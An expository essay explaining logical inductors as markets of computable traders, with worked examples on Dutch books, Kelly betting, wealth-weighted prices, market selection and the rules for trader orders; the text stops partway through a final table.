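# Logical inductors as markets of computable traders: how money moves to the trader who beats the price

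## What is traded: claims, shares and proofs

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, and these probabilities change from day to day. Computer programs trade in the claims, and the price of a claim on a given day is the market's probability that it is true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, 2016) defined logical inductors and showed how to compute one.

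The market is meant to price claims sensibly well before anyone proves or refutes them. A claim's price should be high if a proof will eventually turn up and low if a refutation will. Where no quick method can tell which claims will be proved and which refuted, prices should be close to the proportion that will be proved. This pricing rests on a guarantee that no fast program can win without limit by trading in the market while risking only a limited amount.

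In an abridged draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues explained the intuition in terms of wealth. Foolish traders soon lose their money, while brilliant ones make a fortune and trade in larger volumes, so prices come to reflect the brilliant traders. To judge this explanation, we need to know what a trader can own in this market and what it means for that holding to have value.

### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

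A person can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unsure what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss the person did not see, thinking will not settle the question, and they have to go and look. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the person already has everything that determines the answer and lacks only the time to calculate it. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical.

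Mathematicians often face the second kind. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, many people felt a little surer of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes lie two apart. It is hard to say how much surer they should have been. The same difficulty arises outside pure mathematics. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a program that can read another program's source code and, before finding a proof either way, has to decide how confident to be that the other will cooperate.

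Standard probability theory leaves no room for such middling degrees of confidence. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B.

Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from ordinary arithmetic, and so "1+1=2" implies it. A person who obeys the rule must then be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If B is false, the same reasoning applies to its denial, so B gets probability 0. Someone who has not done the calculation would naturally answer about 10 percent, but the rule forbids that in both cases.

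The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three strengths of the axiom behind this rule. The weakest requires probability 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", so it doesn't require certainty about a digit of pi. The stronger ones extend the requirement to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. But even the weakest version is too strict for real people, as an example in Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) illustrates. A first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables meets the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, known as Peirce's Law. It is true whatever p and q are, so the axiom requires the student to be certain of it at once. Yet there seems to be nothing wrong with starting out unsure and becoming surer with each row of the table.

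One repair is to apply the rule only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues cite versions of this by the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 and by Paul Christiano in 2014. It removes the absurd demand, but it gives no guidance on what to believe before a proof is found, which is the situation with every open conjecture.

### The bookmaker who knows one more fact

The market descends from an old argument for the rule that causes the trouble. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probabilities as the prices at which that person would bet. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at those prices, that together lose money however things turn out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives probability 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. A bookmaker sells this person a one-dollar bet on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly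 one of the bets will pay, so the customer loses 2 cents whatever happens. The usual conclusion is that rational probabilities have to obey the axioms of probability. Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, as Vineberg notes in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), and philosophers have argued since about what he meant it to show.

This argument proves too much when applied to logical claims. A bookmaker who has worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money without risk from a customer who has not. Eells pressed this objection in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains his point: the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the customer lacks, so the only customer safe from every bookmaker is one who knows all of logic. *Slightly more realistic personal probability*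 (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) had already objected that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

Both philosophers wanted a weaker test. Under the classical argument, a person is irrational if their bets lose in every logically possible world. In Pettigrew's reconstruction, Hacking instead required the bets to lose in every world the person has not yet ruled out, which may include a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes. Learning a logical fact then removes some worlds from the list, just as learning that it is raining does.

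The 2016 construction is close to this in spirit, but two differences make it computable. A mechanical process, the same for everybody, does the removing, and only fast programs can act as the bookmaker. The limit to fast programs owes something to Scott Aaronson's argument that any account of logical uncertainty must consider how much computation a problem takes.

### Shares and prices

A share is a contract on one sentence, worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. When a share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" costs 10 cents, the market's probability for that sentence is 10 percent. Traders can buy or sell at this price. They can also sell shares they do not own, which means they receive the price now and owe 1 dollar per share if the sentence is true.

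The market is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence in the language and a new column every day. In the market they construct, each column has only finitely many non-zero entries, so a price of 0 may be only the default for a sentence the market has not yet evaluated.

The spreadsheet also avoids the question of what it means to know something. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count a much longer row of ones, although they had the rule all along. It is hard to say whether they knew the answer before they counted. With the spreadsheet, we only have to check whether the cell for that sentence contains a number close to 1 on a given day.

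### Where the facts come from

New facts reach the market through a deductive process, a computable procedure that keeps a finite list of proved sentences and can add to it each day but never remove any. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. On day n, the list contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long appears on day one million. Garrabrant and colleagues give this example and also describe the process as a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to an official database.

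A market can easily keep up with such a process by pricing every sentence at 0 and raising the price to 1 when the sentence appears on the list. This market eventually prices every theorem correctly, but its prices are useless for questions that are still open. The hard part is anticipating the list, so that a theorem due on day one million already has a high price on day one thousand.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there are sentences it can neither prove nor refute, so neither they nor their negations ever appear on the list. Shares in these sentences trade like any others but never settle, so the value of a holding is less obvious than it looks.

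### What a holding is worth

The 2016 paper uses Hacking's idea of worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, however absurdly. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys propositional logic, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are.

These conditions are weak because propositional logic does not connect a general statement with its instances. On an early day, there are plausible worlds in which Goldbach's conjecture is true, so every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and yet 100 is not. These worlds are ruled out only when the list contains enough theorems to expose the contradiction. Because the conditions are weak, a computer can check them. For any finite collection of sentences, a program can go through the combinations of true and false and find which ones fit the list so far. No program can run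 the corresponding check against everything that arithmetic will ever prove.

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value that its shares have in that world. Another way to arrive at the same number is to add up, over all its trades,

(number of shares) × (value of a share in the world − price of the share),

with sales as negative numbers of shares. If the world is plausible, the result is a plausible net worth. A trader usually has several of these on the same day. One share bought at 25 cents gives a net worth of plus 75 cents in the worlds where the sentence is true and minus 25 cents in the others, and if the sentence is undecidable both figures stay plausible for ever.

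Sales work the same way. In an example from the 2016 paper, a trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of its denial at 5 cents, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader spends 3.60 dollars and takes in 1.13, for a net outlay of 2.47 dollars. Before the list contains "1+1=2", there is a plausible world in which that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. In that world, the shares the trader bought are worthless, it owes 4 dollars on the shares it sold, and its net worth is minus 6.47 dollars. Once "1+1=2" is on the list, only Goldbach's conjecture remains in doubt, and the trader's net worth is 0.53 dollars if the conjecture is true or 1.53 dollars if it is false.

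The proof in that example settles one of the sentences in the portfolio, but a proof need not do so. Garrabrant and colleagues take two sentences, A and B, such that arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, which costs 5 dollars. As long as nothing on the list bears on either sentence, there are four cases.

| A | B | Value of the shares (dollars) | Net worth (dollars) | Plausible before the proof of "A or B" | Plausible after it |
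|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 20 | +15 | yes | yes |
| true | false | 10 | +5 | yes | yes |
| false | true | 10 | +5 | yes | yes |
| false | false | 0 | −5 | yes | no |

Before the proof, the trader may be down 5 dollars. When "A or B" appears on the list, it rules out the bottom row, and the shares are worth at least 5 dollars more than they cost in every remaining world. The trader only had to notice that the prices were inconsistent, since 50 cents bought a pair of shares that would turn out to be worth at least a dollar. It didn't have to know which of the two sentences was true. This is the 2-cent Dutch book with the roles changed, since the market quotes the bad prices and the trader is the bookmaker.

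Sometimes a trader doesn't need to wait for a proof. Suppose a sentence and its negation each cost 40 cents a share. Propositional logic alone makes exactly one of them true in every plausible world, so from the first day a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and hold a pair worth a dollar.

A trader's wealth in this market is a range of valuations that the proofs so far allow. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a dealer who pays a dollar per share when the deductive process releases the sentence, but they warn that this image is incomplete, and they give the portfolio of A and B as the reason. The deductive process will never release either sentence, so the dealer will never pay out on them. The trader's 5 dollars is the lowest valuation in the range, and it may never turn into cash. A new proof can raise the bottom of the range or lower the top, even on a day when the trader does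 nothing.

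## How winnings shift the price in a small market

Garrabrant and colleagues' intuition was that good traders grow rich and so come to set the price. This is hard to check when a trader's wealth is a range of valuations that may never narrow to one figure. It is much easier in a small market where each claim turns out true or false before trading opens on the next, because each trader's wealth is then a single number.

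*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a market of this kind with a fixed group of bettors. Each bettor has a belief about every claim, and all of them stake money by the same rule. The price is whatever makes purchases equal sales. The market takes no fee, so money moves between bettors but the total stays the same. The bettors take the price as given and don't try to influence it, which is reasonable in a crowd but a simplification when there are only two.

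### How much to stake

Suppose a share costs 65 cents and a bettor knows that 80 percent of claims like this one are true. Each share gains 15 cents on average, so a bettor who wanted the largest expected winnings would spend everything on shares. One false claim would then wipe them out. If they did this ten times, their chance of still having any money would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

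A Kelly bettor instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. The logarithm suits repeated bets because gains and losses multiply. Someone who loses half their money and then gains half has 75 percent of what they started with, and logarithms turn such products into sums. A bettor with wealth w who buys q shares at price m will have w + q(1 − m) if the claim is true and w − qm if it is false. If the bettor's probability for the claim is p, the quantity to maximise is

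p ln(w + q(1 − m)) + (1 − p) ln(w − qm).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the number of shares to buy:

q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

A negative q means selling. At a price of 0.65, a bettor who believes the probability is 0.8 stakes about 43 percent of their wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues support the Kelly rule by citing the classic result that, over a long enough series of bets, a bettor who follows it almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who sizes bets differently.

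### The price is an average weighted by wealth

Purchases equal sales when all the orders add up to zero. The factor m(1 − m) is the same for every bettor, so it drops out, and what remains is that the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − m) over all bettors must be zero. If we measure each bettor's wealth as a share of the total, so that the shares add up to 1, this means

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

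Two bettors have 50 dollars each. The first assigns every claim a probability of 0.8 and the second assigns 0.5, so the price is 0.65. At this price, the first bettor spends 21.43 dollars on 32.97 shares. The second sells those shares and will lose 11.54 dollars if the claim is true.

The price exactly equals this average only because the bettors maximise the logarithm of their wealth. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, varied the bettors' attitude to risk. When beliefs lie symmetrically around their mean, bettors bolder than Kelly bettors tend to produce a price between the mean and one half, while more cautious bettors produce a price further from one half than the mean. In Gjerstad's calculations, the price stayed close to the mean belief at the levels of caution that empirical studies usually find.

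Economists also use the weighted average as a benchmark for real markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) applies it to the complaint that people who bet on elections are not typical voters. According to the paper, the price depends on whether the money is unrepresentative, since a trader who commits few dollars hardly affects the price.

### Settlement follows Bayes' rule

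When the claim turns out true, a bettor has w + q(1 − m), and putting in the Kelly order reduces this to w × p/m. When it turns out false, the result is w × (1 − p)/(1 − m). In both cases, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

(the probability the bettor gave to what happened) / (the probability the market gave to it).

In the example, if the claim is true, the first bettor's share of the money rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8/0.65 = 0.615 and the second's falls to 0.385. The next price is 0.685, although neither bettor has changed their mind. If the claim is false, the shares become 0.286 and 0.714.

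The wealth shares change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose we knew that one of the two bettors had the right probabilities, and we thought each equally likely to be the one. After seeing a true claim, we would multiply the first bettor's 0.5 by 0.8 and the second's 0.5 by 0.5, then divide each result by their sum, 0.65. This gives 0.615 and 0.385, the same as the wealth shares. Wealth shares therefore behave like the probabilities that each bettor is right, and the price behaves like the forecast of someone who holds those probabilities.

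Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held random, fixed beliefs between 0 and 1 about the probability of an event. The true probability was 0.5. After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two thirds. The spread of wealth across beliefs matched the curve that a statistician with no prior opinion would calculate after seeing 10 successes in 15 trials. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, although no bettor changed their belief.

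### How far the price can fall behind the best bettor

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what turned out true, added up over all claims. Lower is better. On a single true claim, the log loss is 0.223 for the bettor at 0.8, 0.431 for a price of 0.65, and 0.693 for the bettor at 0.5.

Let L be the market's total log loss and Lᵢ the total for bettor i. Multiplying together the changes in wealth from every claim shows that

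final share of bettor i = starting share × e^(L − Lᵢ),

and taking logarithms gives

L − Lᵢ = ln(final share / starting share).

The market's log loss therefore exceeds a bettor's by exactly the logarithm of the factor by which that bettor's share has grown. Since no share can grow beyond 1,

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1 / starting share).

This bound doesn't increase with the number of claims. If a thousand bettors start with equal amounts of money, the market's total log loss can exceed the best bettor's by at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, whether they bet on a hundred claims or a million. The bound also holds wherever the claims come from, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the market do as badly as possible. This is helpful for mathematics, where a claim might be about a digit of pi, which isn't random.

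The equation also limits how good the price can be. Wealth shares always add up to 1, so at least one bettor must finish with a share no smaller than the one they started with. That bettor's log loss is no higher than the market's, so over a whole series of claims, a market of Kelly bettors never has a lower log loss than its best member. The market is still useful because nobody has to know in advance who the best member is.

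The two bettors now bet on ten claims. Each true claim multiplies the ratio of the first bettor's wealth to the second's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each false claim multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The order of the claims doesn't affect the final ratio.

| True claims out of 10 | First bettor's share (believes 0.8) | Next price | Market's excess log loss over the better bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.529 | 0.591 |
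| 6 | 0.300 | 0.590 | 0.336 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.690 | 0.234 |
| 8 | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.557 |
| 9 | 0.965 | 0.789 | 0.657 |

With 8 true claims, the first bettor's log loss is 5.004, the second's is 6.931 and the market's is 5.561. The market's loss exceeds the first bettor's by 0.557, which is within the bound of ln 2, or 0.693. The bound is ln 2 because each bettor started with half the money. The excess is small when the bettors finish with similar amounts of money and approaches the bound when one of them holds nearly all of it.

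### Calibration alone earns nothing

In the run with 8 true claims, the bettor who grew rich had said 0.8 each time, and 80 percent of the claims were true. Statisticians call such a forecaster calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the claims the forecaster puts at 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses. However, calibration does not determine which bettor gains money.

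Two bettors bet on a series of claims, half of which are true. The first says 0.5 every time and is perfectly calibrated. The second can tell the true claims from the false ones, and says 0.9 for each true claim and 0.1 for each false one. The second bettor is badly calibrated, because the claims given 0.9 are true every time instead of nine times in ten. Yet with every claim, the ratio of the second bettor's wealth to the first's is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If they start with 50 dollars each, the first bettor has 28 cents left after ten claims.

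The result follows from the bettors' log losses. The bettor at 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 on each claim, and the other has 0.105. Forecasters can lower their log loss by being calibrated and by giving true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Someone who says 0.5 about everything never does the second.

Other measures of accuracy can give a different ranking from log loss. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market prices them at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster is slightly better by the sum of squared errors, with 0.918 against the market's 0.980, but a Kelly bettor with the forecaster's beliefs loses an average of 28 cents on every dollar. The forecaster's expected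 log loss is 2.73, against 2.09 for the market, because they gave the most likely outcome a probability of only 0.04.

The same forecaster could have made money by betting differently. If they hold a number of shares equal to twice the difference between their forecast and the price, selling where the difference is negative, their expected profit is 14 cents. Gu and colleagues prove a general version of this. A score is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. Every strictly proper score has a matching way to size bets that earns an expected profit whenever the forecast beats the price on that score, as long as the bets don't move the price too much. So which kind of accuracy makes money depends on how people bet, and among Kelly bettors, those with lower log loss grow richer.

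### Betting too much

A forecaster who knows the right probabilities can still go broke by betting too much. Suppose 80 percent of claims are true and the price stays at 0.65. A Kelly bettor who knows the true frequency stakes 43 percent of their wealth each time, and in the long run their wealth grows by about 5.6 percent per claim. If they double the stake to 86 percent, their wealth shrinks by about 8 percent per claim, even though each bet still has a positive expected profit.

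Overconfidence has the same effect, because a Kelly bettor's stake depends on their belief. In another example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the forecaster says 0.9. Buying shares makes money on average, but a Kelly bettor who believes 0.9 stakes 80 percent of their wealth, whereas one who knew the true probability would stake 20 percent. Over a long series of claims, the overconfident bettor's wealth shrinks by about a quarter per claim.

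Bad bet sizing also distorts the price. If the two bettors from the worked example both maximised their expected winnings, the price would be 0.50. The first would spend all 50 dollars on 100 shares, and the second, who sees no advantage either way at that price, would have to stake everything on the other side for the market to clear. The first false claim would then leave all the money with the bettor who believes 0.5, even if 80 percent of later claims were true. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that in mixed markets, a Kelly bettor comes to dominate other bettors whose log loss is the same or worse. The Kelly bettor may also take the money from someone with a better log loss who sizes their bets badly, and the price will then follow the worse forecaster.

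Some empirical evidence of this gap between forecasting and earning comes from a leaderboard, cited by Gu and colleagues, that turned AI systems' forecasts into trades on prediction markets. Every system lost money, although several had forecast better than the market by standard scores. Trading costs may explain part of the losses, but the examples above show that badly sized bets can lose money even without those costs.

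### Betting too little

Professional gamblers tend to bet less than Kelly's rule recommends, a practice known as fractional Kelly betting. *KellyBench* (2026) describes how Bill Benter, who applied the rule on a large scale, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to protect himself against errors in his own estimates. Such caution is reasonable, since Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of all forecasts outperformed 99.7 percent of the participants.

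They also show that a fractional Kelly bettor behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor with a different belief. Someone who believes p and stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets as if they believed

λp + (1 − λ)m,

which is a compromise between their own view and the price. Their influence on the price then depends on their wealth multiplied by λ.

A cautious bettor can trail a less accurate forecaster for a long time. Suppose 80 percent of claims are true, and a large crowd that assigns each claim a probability of 0.5 keeps the price near 0.5. If a bettor correctly assigns 0.8 but stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount, her money grows by about 7 percent per claim. If a rival assigns 0.75 and stakes the full Kelly amount, his money grows by about 20 percent per claim. The better forecaster starts to catch up only when the price has come close to 0.75.

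The price is also less steady when all the bettors are cautious. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled near 0.5. The price behaved like an average that gives recent rounds more weight than old ones.

### When somebody is right, and when nobody is

Economists have long argued that markets ruin traders with wrong beliefs, leaving the others to set prices. They call this market selection. The best-known proofs are by Blume and Easley (2006) and Sandroni (2000). As Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) summarise them in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive. The proofs require a complete market, where traders can bet on every possible outcome, and traders who plan their spending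 and saving optimally and are equally patient. Patience matters because a good forecaster who spends faster than everyone else can end up with a smaller share of the wealth even while winning bets.

A newer result needs far weaker assumptions about the other traders. Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin (2024), in *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets*, studied a market where bettors put money into a pool and those who backed the right outcome divide it. If one bettor always gives the correct probabilities and keeps staking at least a fixed fraction of their wealth, the market's forecast converges to the truth whatever strategies the others use. The bettor's probabilities can be slightly wrong, as long as the squares of the errors add up to a finite total. Errors that shrink like 1/t over t rounds meet this condition, but errors that shrink like 1/√t shrink too slowly.

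Kets and colleagues proved that among Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the one with the lowest expected log loss ends up with all the money and the price converges to that bettor's belief, even if no bettor is right. In their main example, one trader believes 0.3, the other believes 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6. The trader who believes 0.8 ends up with all the money, so the price converges to 0.8. Blume and Easley had obtained a similar result in 1992 for a somewhat different market. The winner is not always the trader whose belief is nearest the true probability. If the true probability in the example were between 0.55 and about 0.561, 0.8 would be the nearer belief, but the trader who believes 0.3 would win.

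The price improves if both traders are fractional Kelly bettors, who stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because neither can then drive the other out. Suppose both stake a fifth of the Kelly amount, and the trader who believes 0.8 already has nearly all the money. The price is then close to 0.8, and the trader who believes 0.3 bets as if they believed 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7. That is nearer to the true 0.6 than the price is, so the poorer trader starts winning money back. The price therefore moves around between the two traders' beliefs.

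Kets and colleagues simulated such markets and found that with very small stakes the average price matched the true probability. They conjectured that this holds generally as stakes shrink towards zero. Their simulations turned out to be unreliable. According to *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021), their method did not properly account for the strong dependence between successive prices or the lasting influence of starting wealth. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, solved the model mathematically and found that, outside special cases, prices do not converge to the true probability even on average. They did confirm the weaker claim that when several fractional Kelly bettors survive, the average price is closer to the truth, measured by lost information, than any one bettor's belief. By contrast, the price in a market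 of full Kelly bettors is never closer to the truth than the best bettor's belief.

*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes work by Bouchaud and Farmer on traders who never come to agree and so never stop trading. Bold bets that succeed make a few of them enormously rich for a while. The wealth-weighted average of their beliefs can then be far from the plain average, and the price does not reflect the true probability.

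Bad forecasters survive in the fractional Kelly market by taking less risk, but De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can also survive by taking more risk and earning higher returns for it. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model in which careless traders survive because careful ones make the market easier to trade in. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes how well each type of trader does instead of deriving it from prices.

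### Bettors who learn

Real forecasters rarely have fixed beliefs. Someone who estimates a frequency from t past outcomes is typically off by about 1/√t. The squared errors are about 1/t, so their sum grows without limit, like ln t. By the condition of Badulina and colleagues, such a learner cannot survive against a bettor who knows the true probability, even though the learner's forecasts converge to it.

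Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) worked this out for several kinds of learners in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. They define a bettor's regret as the amount by which the bettor's log loss exceeds that of the best fixed belief in hindsight. The log of the ratio of two bettors' wealth changes by exactly the difference between their regrets. A bettor therefore survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

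Regret that grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds may not be low enough in a market, although computer scientists usually consider a learning method with such regret successful because its regret per round falls to zero. If one learner's regret after T claims is ln T and another's is half that, after a million claims the first has about a thousandth of the second's wealth. Both lose to a Bayesian learner who starts with a finite list of possible probabilities that includes the true one, because that learner's expected regret never exceeds a constant.

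The Bayesian loses this advantage if the true probability is missing from the list, however close the nearest entry is. They settle on that nearest entry and lose a little on every claim, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of claims. The slower learner, who assumed less, ends up with the money. Easley and colleagues found that tiny random mistakes in applying Bayes' rule have the same result. If the error is small, the difference may take a very long time to show in practice, but these results mean that no way of learning is best against all competitors.

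A Kelly bettor who gives a claim probability 1 stakes all their money on it. If the claim is false, they have nothing left to bet and cannot recover.

### When claims stay open

The calculations so far assume that each claim is decided before anyone trades again. If bets are still open, the price depends on the bettors' existing positions as well as on their wealth and beliefs. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for this case. After the first trade between the two bettors in the earlier example, the first has 32.97 shares and the second owes those shares. Before the claim is decided, the first bettor raises their belief from 0.8 to 0.9. At the old price of 0.65, each bettor's cash and shares together are still worth 50 dollars, so the weighted average of their beliefs would put the new price at 0.70, but the formula gives 0.708.

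This correction is small, and it depends on the claim eventually being decided. In a market for mathematical claims, a share may stay open for a million days or forever, so a settlement may never move money from the worse forecaster to the better one. The logical inductor therefore controls its traders with a budget based on what they could plausibly lose, and its guarantee limits what they can win instead of comparing log losses.

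## Who may trade, and what counts as beating the market

A trader in a logical inductor is any program that produces orders in a prescribed format once a day. Unlike the Kelly bettors in the small market, who each had a belief about every claim and all sized their bets by the same rule, a trader doesn't need beliefs or a set rule for sizing its bets. It may use one fact about two sentences and ignore everything else. The market guarantees that no fast program of this kind will beat it, so the strength of that guarantee depends on what an order may contain and what counts as beating the market.

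### What an order contains

An order names finitely many sentences and gives a number of shares for each, with negative numbers for sales. It also records the cash that changes hands. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys 3 shares of a sentence A at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of a sentence B at 30 cents. The purchase costs 1.20 dollars and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the trade as a whole is

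−0.60 + 3A − 2B.

If a true sentence is valued at 1 dollar and a false one at 0, the trade is worth 2.40 dollars if only A is true and minus 2.60 dollars if only B is true. At the day's prices, every trade is worth 0, because the trader pays the market's price for whatever it buys. A trader can gain only if the prices differ from the truth values that the proofs allow.

The numbers of shares may depend on the prices, so the trader submits a formula for each number. The procedure on day n is as follows. The trader's program receives the number n and runs until it has written its formulas, in which prices up to and including day n appear as variables. The market then sets the day's prices. Putting these into the formulas gives the number of shares of each sentence, and the cash follows from the shares and the prices. In general, an order has the form

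c + x₁A₁ + x₂A₂ + … + xₖAₖ, where c = −(x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + … + xₖpₖ).

Here each x is a formula and each p is the day's price of the corresponding sentence. The order depends on that day's prices, even though the program finishes running before the market sets them.

Garrabrant and colleagues allow only a few ingredients in the formulas: prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and the operation 1/max(1, x). This last operation is a safe form of division, since the denominator is never less than 1. Together, the ingredients also provide subtraction, the smaller of two values, absolute values, and division by any quantity that stays above some fixed positive number. For example, the formula

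max(0, price of A on day 6 − price of B on day 7)

gives 0.3 if the two prices are 0.5 and 0.2, and 0 whenever B costs more than A.

A trader can also work out how many shares it already owns and limit its next purchase accordingly, because the formulas for today's orders may contain copies of the formulas for all its earlier orders.

### Buying the cheaper of two equivalent sentences

A sentence A and its double negation "not not A" have the same truth value in every plausible world, because propositional logic requires it. If their prices differ, a trader can profit without knowing anything about A. Let a be the price of A and b the price of "not not A". Garrabrant and colleagues' example is a trader that orders

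(b − a) shares of A and (a − b) shares of "not not A".

Suppose the price of A, a, is 40 cents and the price of "not not A", b, is 50 cents. The trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. In every plausible world, what it owns is worth as much as what it owes, so it keeps 1 cent. If the prices are swapped, it sells A and buys "not not A" for the same profit. In general, the profit is (b − a)², with prices in dollars.

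If the market keeps this 10-cent gap open forever, the trader's profit grows by a cent a day without limit. If the gap shrinks, this trader's total profit may stay limited. For example, if the gap on day n is 1/n dollars, the daily profits are 1/n² dollars and total less than 1.65 dollars over all time. But a second trader can multiply the same orders by n, which makes its daily profit n × 1/n² = 1/n dollars, and these profits add up without limit. A market that withstands every fast trader has to withstand both, so it must close the gap faster than it would need to against the first trader alone.

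### Why orders must be continuous

The permitted formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly. This excludes the instruction "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one". Formulas must be continuous because some sentences are about the market itself.

Because the market is a program, arithmetic can describe what it does. The diagonal lemma, which Gödel used to construct a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, also lets us write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Writing it requires the text of the market's program but doesn't require running the program, so even a fast trader can write the sentence for day one million.

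No price for this sentence is correct on day n. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one whenever it was 50 cents or more would gain more than 50 cents on every purchase and at least 50 cents on every sale.

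Such a trader also leaves the market without a clearing price. If nobody else is trading, the market clears only at a price where the trader orders nothing. This trader switches from buying one share to selling one at 50 cents, and its order is never zero.

The nearest permitted order, with p as the price, is something like

max(−1, min(1, 100 × (0.5 − p))).

This trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less, sells a full share at 51 cents or more, and trades a fraction of a share in between. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing. Any continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them, and the market maker relies on this to set prices. A trader may replace the 100 with a million and react to much smaller differences, but it can't make the slope infinite. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement to mean that each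 trader can read the prices only to some finite precision.

They also mention ways to loosen the format. A trader could submit a range of acceptable trades, such as anything between buying one share and selling one when the price is exactly 50 cents. Or, instead of seeing prices, traders might receive random answers of "true" or "false", with the price as the chance of "true". But they argue that without some condition of this sort, a market can't predict its own prices accurately.

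### Limited losses and unlimited gains

At the end of each day n, we calculate a trader's net worth in every world that is plausible on day n. The trader beats, or "exploits", the market if these values, taken together over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. By day 99, the trader has spent $49.50 and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its net worth in that world is −$49.50, the lowest it reaches. From day 100, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by $50 and gains another 50 cents each day.

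Small changes to the example give different verdicts. In the table, an undecidable sentence is one that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute.

| What the trader buys | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth | Does it exploit the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share of "1+1=2" a day, always at 50 cents | −49.50 dollars | no limit | yes |
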